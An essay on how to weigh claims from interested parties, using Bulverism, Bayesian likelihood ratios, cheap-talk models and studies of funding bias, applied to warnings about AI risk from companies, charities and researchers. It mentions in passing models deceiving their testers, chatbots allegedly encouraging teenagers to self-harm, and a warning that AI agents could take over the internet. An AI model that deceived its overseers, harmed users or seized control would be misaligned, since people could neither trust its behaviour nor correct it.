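C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, called a common version of the fallacy Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor named Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which Worldview Bulletin reprints, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concludes that he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain why they made the mistake, without ever refuting them.

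Lewis objects to explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, he compares a system of thought to a sum, which we can check only by working through it. Speculating about what someone hoped the answer would be doesn't help. Once we have found a mistake, we may look for its psychological cause. A reader commenting on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) cites another line from the essay, in which the Bulverist credits himself with reasons and his opponent only with causes. Each camp in the AI dispute could dismiss the other's arguments this way indefinitely, since both have something to gain from being believed.

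### Arguments that a reader can check

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) gives a probabilistic version of Lewis's rule. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, without explanation, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist more. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that checkout, and the listener knows enough to follow them. The geologist's fame now gives him a minor advantage at best.

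Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, a true claim tends to have good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. Once we know the argument, the expert's belief has little to add:

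P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

A motive affects what people say, but it can't make a valid proof invalid. If a company publishes a safety test and a reader reproduces the result, the company's profits no longer bear on whether that result is correct.

The equation holds only if the reader has the whole argument and understands it. Yudkowsky concedes that authority always matters somewhat, because a better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and judging a step may take thirty years of experience. The first commenter objected that full technical cases are rare even among specialists, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments. Another commenter, writing seventeen years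 later, thought people trust their own evaluations too much. Popular cranks persuade audiences who wrongly think they can follow the details, and a partial check can miss a single flaw that ruins the argument.

Much of what the public hears about AI risk is impossible to check, even partly. If a company announces that an unreleased model tried to deceive its testers, or that the model behaved perfectly, outsiders have little evidence except the company's word.

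### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who has to choose between two experts and can't judge the subject directly. He lists five sources of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

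Arguments can help even a novice who can't tell whether the premises are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, because a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems when they copy one another. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, so that her belief raises the claim's probability from 10% to 31%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently would raise it to 64%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first believes, the probability stays at 31%. Goldman shows that it also stays there if the second expert follows the first only 80% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when the first is wrong. Credentials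 have the same weakness, because they ultimately depend on agreement with the people who award them.

Goldman agrees with common sense that if one expert has a clear bias, another has none that we know of, and we have nothing else to go on, we should trust the second more. An interest can distort a sincere opinion as well as motivate a lie. He cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with company sponsors. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings, and in that case their colleagues' agreement is no safeguard. This could be true of people who study AI catastrophe as well as of people who build AI.

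Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of these records themselves, because some statements become easy to verify with time. Ordinary people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Predictions about what AI systems will be able to do next year can be checked in the same way, but nobody could use the success of an extinction prediction to decide whom to trust.

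The forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies the test to Yudkowsky's past views. It argues that it was unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident of a fast take-off, a sudden jump to very powerful AI, because the arguments then had significant gaps. Judging the reasoning behind a forecast like this is hard for a novice. The author also considered dropping another example after commenters suggested a more favourable interpretation of it, so interpreting a track record can also require expertise. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that Goldman's approach as a whole will reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement.

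### What a motive does to a warning

Suppose a laboratory has built a new system, and we think there is a 10% probability that it is dangerous. If the system is dangerous, the laboratory will warn the public with probability 0.8. If it isn't, the probability of a warning is 0.2, because the staff may be mistaken. The likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, so a warning raises them to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

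A critic now points out that warnings attract publicity. If the wish for publicity raises the chance of a warning about a safe system from 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the warning raises the probability of danger to only about 13%. If it raises the chance to 0.8, the ratio is 1 and the warning leaves the probability at 10%. To argue for a probability below 10%, the critic would have to show that the laboratory is more likely to warn about a safe system than about a dangerous one.

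A laboratory's warning could be evidence against danger. A laboratory with a dangerous system might keep quiet for fear that the government would shut it down, while one with a harmless system might enjoy sounding formidable. If the chance of a warning is 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, a warning lowers the probability of danger to about 5%. But a critic who argues this needs evidence both that a laboratory with a dangerous system would keep quiet and that one with a harmless system would exaggerate. Showing that the laboratory profits from publicity supports only the second claim.

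Silence also has a likelihood ratio, and the same motives affect it. The table gives the probability of danger after a warning and after silence, given a prior probability of 10%.

| The laboratory's motive | Chance of warning if dangerous | Chance of warning if safe | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond honest reporting | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 3% |
| Some wish for publicity | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
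| Strong wish for publicity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% |
| Publicity if safe, fear of closure if dangerous | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5% | 25% |
| Fear of losing sales | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% | 7% |

A laboratory that wants publicity has a reason to warn whether or not there is danger, so its warnings are weaker evidence of danger and its silence is weaker evidence of safety. Anyone who ignores its warnings because it would have given them anyway should also take no comfort if they stop. A laboratory that fears losing sales seldom warns, so its silence is also weak evidence of safety, but a warning from it raises the probability of danger to more than half.

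A company's reassurance that its system is safe is evidence only if the company would be less likely to give it when the system was dangerous. Suppose the company would call the system safe with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.3 if it were dangerous. Its reassurance then lowers the probability of danger from 10% to under 4%. If the wish to sell makes the company call a dangerous system safe with probability 0.9 as well, the probability of danger stays at 10%.

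We rarely know how strong a speaker's motive is. Someone who thinks the laboratory is equally likely to be honest or to have a strong wish for publicity should average the chances of a warning in the first and third rows. This gives 0.8 if the system is dangerous and 0.5 if it is safe. The ratio is 1.6, so a warning raises the probability of danger to about 15%. Suspicion this strong removes roughly three quarters of the warning's effect.

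### When a listener can learn from an interested party

Economists who study communication start from what the speaker wants and work out what a listener can learn. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their models into two kinds. In models of verifiable disclosure, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In models of cheap talk, they can say anything. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) defines cheap talk as a game in which nobody's preferences depend directly on the message.

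*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the classic model of cheap talk, in which a sender knows the truth and a receiver has to act on what the sender says. The paper shows that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose the danger of a system is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The government wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, and the company wants them 10 points laxer. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. If the government believed exact figures, the company would report a danger 10 points too low. The government would learn to add 10, the company would subtract more, and soon the government could learn nothing from exact figures.

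The company can still credibly send two vague messages, however. It says "low" if the danger is below 70 and "high" if it is above, and the government sets rules at 35 or 85, the midpoint of the reported range. When the danger is exactly 70, the company would like rules at 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between them. At any other level of danger, it prefers the response to the true message, so it gains nothing by lying.

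If the company wanted the rules only 1 point laxer, it could credibly send as many as seven different messages. If it wanted them 25 or more points laxer, the government would learn nothing. In that outcome, which economists call babbling, the company's message doesn't depend on the truth and the government ignores it. The size of a conflict of interest therefore matters more than whether one exists.

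Verifiable disclosure can be much more informative. Imagine that a safety test has five equally likely scores, with 1 the worst, and that companies can hide their scores but not fake them. If the government took silence to mean an average score of 3, companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so companies with a 3 would publish as well. Companies with a 2 would then publish for the same reason. Only companies with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so the government could treat silence as an admission of the worst score.

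Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may be able to learn everything relevant from just one interested party, provided that the decision-maker reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the party wants. Without this reasoning and knowledge, competition between parties is not generally enough to bring out everything relevant, though it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

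Governments would find these conditions hard to meet with AI. In the example, the government has to know that the company ran the test. Otherwise, a company with a bad score can stay silent and pass as one that never ran it. The reporting rules that Casper and colleagues recommend would make such concealment harder, because a developer required to file an assessment can't plausibly claim to have none.

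### Speaking against one's interest

A biased adviser can sometimes be more useful than a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this idea to foreign policy, following a 1985 model by Calvert. If an adviser who nearly always favours a policy opposes it, something is probably wrong with the policy.

Suppose a company would declare its product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 75% of the time if it were dangerous. Starting from a 10% probability of danger, a declaration of safety lowers the probability only to about 8%, while a refusal raises it to about 74%. A warning from a neutral adviser who is right 90% of the time would raise it only to 50%, although reassurance from the same adviser would lower it to about 1%. Calvert concluded that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek advice that favours the option they already prefer. If only a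 strong surprise would change the decision, a friendly adviser may be the best person to supply it, even though consulting one looks closed-minded.

American courts use similar reasoning. They usually exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. But Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement is one that a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true" because it was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances, which is sensible because people sometimes confess falsely, perhaps to protect a friend.

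The court looks at the speaker's interests at the time of the statement. If a company expected a warning about its own product to impress investors, the warning was not a statement against interest, even if it sounds damaging or later lost the company sales.

Speakers can also make themselves more believable by giving something up. Economists study an extreme case called burned money, in which the speaker visibly throws money away as well as talking. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that burning money can allow outcomes that cheap talk alone can't.

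Delaying a product is a more realistic sacrifice. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a company $200 million in sales and earn it publicity worth $50 million. If the company believes the product is dangerous, it also expects the delay to prevent an accident that would cost it $300 million, so it expects to be $150 million better off by delaying. A company that thought the product was safe would expect to be $150 million worse off, so a delay is good evidence that the company believes the product is dangerous. But if the publicity were worth $250 million, both kinds of company would delay, and we could not infer from the delay what a company believed. A sacrifice is therefore evidence of sincerity only if it costs more than an insincere speaker would gain from it.

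Even a perfect signal of this kind shows only that the company is sincere. The company may still be mistaken about the danger, so we need some other reason to trust its judgement.

### Selected evidence

A speaker can mislead people while telling only the truth. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have, but he doesn't mention the signs that the box is empty. In a companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, two owners bid for the arguer's services. His conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, whereas an honest inquirer's conclusion depends on what the boxes look like.

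To interpret selected facts, we need to know how the speaker selected them. Yudkowsky imagines a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and that lands on its favoured side two times in three. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%. If the speaker wants us to believe the coin favours heads, and names three heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is about 59%, since either kind of coin will usually produce that many.

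The same sentence can therefore be strong evidence for a claim, strong evidence against it or almost no evidence. Three alarming chatbot incidents are weak evidence if someone searched millions of conversations to find them, but much stronger evidence if they turned up in the first ten conversations. Similarly, three passed safety tests are weak evidence if the developer ran thirty tests and published only the best results.

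Listeners should not ignore hired arguers altogether. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing case is still some evidence. A weak case can count against the claim. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* treats each argument as a data point and assumes that the listener knows the speaker is showing only the best ones. If the best are poor, the rest are probably worse. Yudkowsky, in the comments on his essay about filtered evidence, said that a listener's belief should rise with each point the arguer makes and drop suddenly when he stops, because the listener then knows he has run out. Another commenter added that if lightning struck the arguer just as he began, the listener should hardly change their mind.

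Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two biased parties, on the theory that one of them will have a reason to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works nearly as well as one honest inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but real questions often have more. In a debate between people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to be easily manageable, for example, neither side has much reason to present evidence that AI will cause serious but limited harm.

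He also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as selective. People annoyed by an argument usually know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to think the speaker is hiding better ones, and the evidence the speaker does present still counts.

### "You only believe that because"

Accusations about motive often take the form of a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* gives the standard structure. The first premise is that some process explains our belief and would have produced it whether or not it was true. The second is that we should abandon a belief when we learn this about it. For example, someone who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous loses their reason for thinking so when they discover that they have a virus that makes people think it.

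Such a belief is like a reading from a moisture meter that reads high in every house. The person with the virus should return to the probability supported by the rest of their evidence, and that evidence may include good studies of skin cancer.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some origin and many origins are good ones. In *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson give the example of telling someone that they wouldn't support the Labour Party if trade unionists hadn't raised them. But a doctor's daughter may believe that smoking causes cancer only because her mother, who knew that it does, told her so. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Roger White doubted that learning the cause of a belief undermines it unless the cause gives us some further reason to think the belief unreliable. "You only worry about AI because you work with people who worry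 about it" is a good objection if those colleagues simply copy one another, but a bad one if the worry comes from tests they have all seen.

Debunking arguments can apply even to people who have checked an argument in full. In another paper from 2010, David Christensen imagines solving a simple logic puzzle with great confidence and then learning that his coffee contained a drug that badly impairs this sort of reasoning. The solver can see the whole puzzle and doesn't need to trust anyone else, but he should still become much less confident, because the drug may have kept him from noticing a mistake. Similarly, readers who have the full argument can ignore the speaker's motives, but their own motives may still affect how they check it. Someone whose salary depends on AI, or whose friends would be shocked to hear that the danger was small, has reason to ask a person with different interests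 to repeat the check.

Most people are much quicker to debunk their opponents than themselves, and this alone can determine their conclusions. Suppose a campaigner warns that a system is dangerous and a company says it is safe. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the reassurance has a ratio of 0.33. If the two speak independently, the combined ratio is 1.33, which raises a 10% probability of danger to about 13%. Both speakers also have motives. Allowing for the campaigner's motive lowers the warning's ratio from 4 to 1.33, and allowing for the company's motive raises the reassurance's ratio from 0.33 to 0.75.

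A reader who discounts only the campaigner will conclude that the probability of danger is about 5%, while one who discounts only the company will conclude that it is 25%. A reader who discounts both gets a combined ratio of 1 and stays at 10%. The statements are the same in all three cases, and each discount is reasonable by itself.

The two sides cancelled out exactly only because of the numbers used. In a real dispute, one speaker may have much more at stake, or may have given reasons that others can check, and then it would be wrong to treat the two alike for the sake of fairness. The larger sum of money is also not always the stronger influence, since a researcher may care more about the respect of twenty colleagues than an executive does about another million dollars.

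Some debunking arguments are so broad that they undermine themselves. Goldman considers the view that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists and never reflect the facts. If that were true, no scientist's agreement would be evidence for anything, and anyone who believed the view on a sociologist's authority would have to stop believing it. Likewise, someone who says that everybody's opinion about AI is a product of money and social pressure gives a reason to distrust all such opinions, including both the opinion that the danger is exaggerated and the opinion that it is not.

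## Studies of how money and role affect judgement

The cleanest way to measure how far an interest distorts judgement is to assign the interest at random. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes by Autor (2006), describes the design of a 1995 experiment in which Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer did this with a lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Pairs of participants, one on each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, guessed what the judge had awarded, and then tried to settle. A guess within $5,000 of the true award earned a bonus, so everyone had a reason to be accurate. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had guessed. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Since chance decided who knew before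 reading, the difference must come from reading the file with a side in mind.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 98 business students, whose course grades depended on how much they won or lost. Plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average $21,783 higher than those of the defendants they faced, although the actual award was only $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle. The other students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was only $4,676, which could easily be chance in a group of 23 pairs, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

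The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful.

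A larger experiment found a strong bias without offering anyone money. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. In all but one semester, they learned their role at most half an hour before a ten-minute argument. In an anonymous survey afterwards, over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued for the trader. Students who had played judges fell in between. In the last two semesters, a random half of the students saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder made no detectable difference.

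Real lawyers overrate their own cases too, but as Spamann points out, they also have some choice about which side to work for. So do people who work on AI, so if a company's researchers and a charity's researchers disagree about the danger, their jobs may have changed their minds or may only reflect what they already thought. The experiments show that a role can change a judgement within an hour, but they don't show how much of the disagreement about AI arises this way.

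### When advisers admit an interest

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found that virtually every policy meant to deal with such conflicts includes disclosure. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosure can make advice worse. In their experiment, which *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes, one participant advised another on the value of a jar of coins. The person taking the advice earned more for an accurate guess, while some advisers earned more if the guess was high. People who received biased advice did not discount it enough even when they knew about the conflict, and advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed.

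A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel that they have given fair warning and are now free to push their own interest, or they may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it.

Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden interest says $24, and the listener takes off $1 and guesses $23. When the interest is disclosed, the adviser says $29, and the listener takes off $4 and guesses $25. The listener is now more suspicious but further from the truth. Disclosure helps only if it increases the listener's discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

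Other laboratory experiments have produced more favourable results for disclosure, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions or social norms can prevent the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, so evidence from outside the laboratory is also useful.

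*Keeping a Clean Reputation* collects mixed field evidence on drug companies' payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law barely changed the average payment, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. These laws may have discouraged casual ties between doctors and companies without ending the closest ones.

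AI research has less disclosure than medicine. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language processing, does not require authors to declare conflicts. They propose a simple statement or checkbox and expect it to considerably reduce the harm. That seems optimistic given the coin-jar results, because a declaration doesn't remove the conflict and readers still don't know how much to discount the paper. Declarations would still be useful, if only because researchers could then compare papers that declare a conflict with those that don't.

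### Changing who pays

The experiments with students and coins do not show what professionals do when their income is at stake. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. Industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For two years, the researchers changed this for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

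"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that changed how pollution auditors were hired and paid. Plants had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. In the experiment, auditors were assigned to plants at random, paid from a central pool, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

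This is strong evidence that the new arrangement caused the improvement, because the researchers assigned plants to it at random and repeated measurements showed the true pollution levels. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the fee and how much from auditors knowing that someone might check their work. Paying AI evaluators from a central fund instead of having developers pay them may therefore not bring the same benefit on its own.

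### Sponsors and conclusions

Researchers can't randomly assign scientists to tobacco companies, so research on sponsorship mostly compares existing studies. In 1998 Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for the articles' quality, topic, date and peer-review status.

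Because we now know that passive smoking is harmful, we can use these figures to estimate how strongly a reassuring review counted as evidence of safety. Authors with industry ties called passive smoking harmless in 29 of 31 reviews, and other authors did so in 10 of 75. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety is highest if authors would always have called passive smoking harmless had it been so. That maximum is 31 ÷ 29, or 1.07, for authors with industry ties and 75 ÷ 10, or 7.5, for the others. A reader who began 50% confident that passive smoking was harmless should have moved to at most 52% after a reassuring review from an author with industry ties, but could have moved as far as 88% after one from an author without them.

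Most sponsorship seems to have a milder effect. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which synthesises medical research, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If an independent study would endorse a good drug 90% of the time and a worthless one 30% of the time, its endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If sponsorship raised the second figure by a third, to 40%, the ratio would fall to 2.25, so a sponsored study would still be useful evidence. People who compare AI companies with tobacco companies are therefore choosing an extreme case, and they need to show that it fits.

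The Cochrane review also found that the usual quality checks could not explain the difference between sponsored and independent studies. Readers who look for obvious flaws in the methods may therefore miss its cause.

These comparisons can't establish that money changed anybody's mind. A manufacturer may mainly sponsor trials of drugs that it has good reason to expect will work, or leave disappointing results unpublished. It may also pay scientists who already agree with it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Imagine 100 honest researchers who each publish one paper, half finding a product harmless and half finding it harmful. If a company pays for 40 of the first half to publish a second paper with the same finding, the share of papers that find the product harmless rises from 50% to 64%. Nobody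 has changed their mind or distorted a result, so it would be unfair to accuse any of these researchers of bias, but a reader who counted papers would still be misled.

Researchers can also bias a result through choices of method that look reasonable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two standards of proof in research on Meta, which owns Facebook. When Meta's own researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time. Collaborations with outside academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter method, which corrected for the number of effects tested. In one of these studies, withdrawing from Facebook reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. Before correction, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance alone was 1.5%, well within the lenient 10% threshold. The correction raised this figure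 to 7.6%, and the study reported no significant effect. Such a correction is good practice in a study that tests many effects, but the lower bar for finding benefits is suspicious. The paper is a commentary that gathers cases, so it doesn't show how common such choices are.

### What researchers have counted in AI

In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This was an early count of financial ties, and most later researchers have counted them too.

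Estimates of how many AI papers have ties to companies depend heavily on what counts as a tie. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation, rising to more than a third in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead counted papers whose authors thanked companies for funding. Across about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the share grew from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They treat these figures as a minimum, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders.

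Company-funded papers are also more likely to be highly cited. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of them met Gnewuch and Ruas's threshold for highly cited papers, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may be buying influence, backing better researchers, or paying for computing power that makes better work possible. Citation counts don't show which explanation is right, and a paper can be influential whether it finds a model safe or dangerous.

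*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the question of danger, and it looks at which topics companies choose. It compared papers from five AI companies and six American universities, using titles and abstracts to find work on risks that arise once products are in use, such as misinformation, medical errors and addictive features. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with these risks. The companies concentrated on testing models and shaping their behaviour before release, and gave increasing attention to existential risk. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, since research on a product's harms could hurt sales.

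The universities did little better, at 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Companies could still contribute to the universities' low figure, because they control the data on how people use their products. The gap is much wider for some topics. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. But the companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability in general, compared with 12% for the universities.

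Money can also shape the evidence by making some methods unaffordable. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies that collect data from people, such as those testing whether a chatbot makes its users emotionally dependent. The researchers agreed that such studies were valuable, but many lacked the time, funding or participants to run them.

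These studies count affiliations, acknowledgements, citations and topics. They treat a paper with a company author the same whether it finds a model deceptive or harmless, so none of them measures whether funding changes what researchers conclude about the danger of AI. Any claim that company money makes AI research too reassuring, or too alarming, has to rely on evidence from another field that funding changes conclusions.

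### Which way the bias runs

Findings about funding bias in tobacco or medical research are easier to apply to AI if we know which conclusion the money favours. A cigarette company had nothing to gain from a finding that smoke was deadly. The incentive is less clear for AI companies, which critics accuse both of hiding dangers and of exaggerating them to make their products look powerful.

Both accusations could be true of the same company if they concern different dangers. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company that published research confirming such a harm would give evidence to the people suing it. Research on whether some future model might escape human control carries much less legal risk, and may even attract investors. So commercial pressure could make companies too reassuring about accidents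 with today's products and too alarming about loss of control. The pattern of research topics fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that many people at these companies sincerely fear loss of control and study what they fear. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the companies' beliefs.

If we know only that AI companies have a conflict of interest, the best we can do is treat their judgements about risk as less precise, because we don't know which way to correct them. Similarly, we can correct a bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too heavy by subtracting 2 kg, but if it could be 2 kg too heavy or 2 kg too light, subtracting could double the error.

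Funding may also affect the judgement of charities that work on AI safety. Many of their donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and a charity that came to think otherwise could lose its income. Even if a charity distorts nothing, its donors can influence the field by funding researchers who already worry about AI, just as a company might select researchers who share its views. Bo and colleagues cite critics who think that the field's ties to effective altruism have made its members too alike in outlook. This suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is even weaker than the evidence about companies. Gnewuch and Ruas, for example, group charities with public agencies, so their figures can't isolate a bias specific to charities.

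As a first step, researchers could collect charity-funded and company-funded papers on the same question, such as whether a particular model deceives its testers, and have readers who don't know the funders rate how alarming each conclusion is. If the charity-funded papers were more alarming, this would show that at least one group was biased, but not which one. Spamann makes the same point about his law students, whose predictions differed by role although nobody knew the right answer. Publicly funded papers might fall between the two, as the students playing judges did, but they wouldn't necessarily be right, since academics have grants to win too.

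Researchers need a check like the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat to find out who is biased, and by how much. For short-term claims about AI, they could ask each group to predict how often a new model will fail in a specified way after release, and then count the failures.

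## Warnings issued by AI companies and their former staff

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing English, and held back the full version because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell when it gave this warning, though by July 2019 it had set up a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

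Larger warnings followed. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it thought criminals could misuse the model's cybersecurity skills. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, he also warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet.

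Some of these claims are easier to check than others. The warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos both concerned misuse. The GPT-2 warning seems to have been overcautious for that model, and outside evaluators could test the Mythos warning. Amodei's claim about a swarm concerns loss of control and has a deadline of September 2027, although a capability that nobody uses would be hard to observe. The 2023 statement gave no date or probability, so almost nothing could show it to be wrong. People who can't check a warning tend to ask why the company gave it.

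### What each explanation predicts

One answer is that the warnings are a form of advertising. Griffin's *The real reason companies are warning* called the 2023 statement reverse marketing, on the grounds that a product that could wipe out the world must be impressive. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, dismissed the limits on Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* points out that OpenAI soon restricted access to a security tool of its own. Either OpenAI was now advertising in the same way, or it had met the same problem that led to the limits on Mythos.

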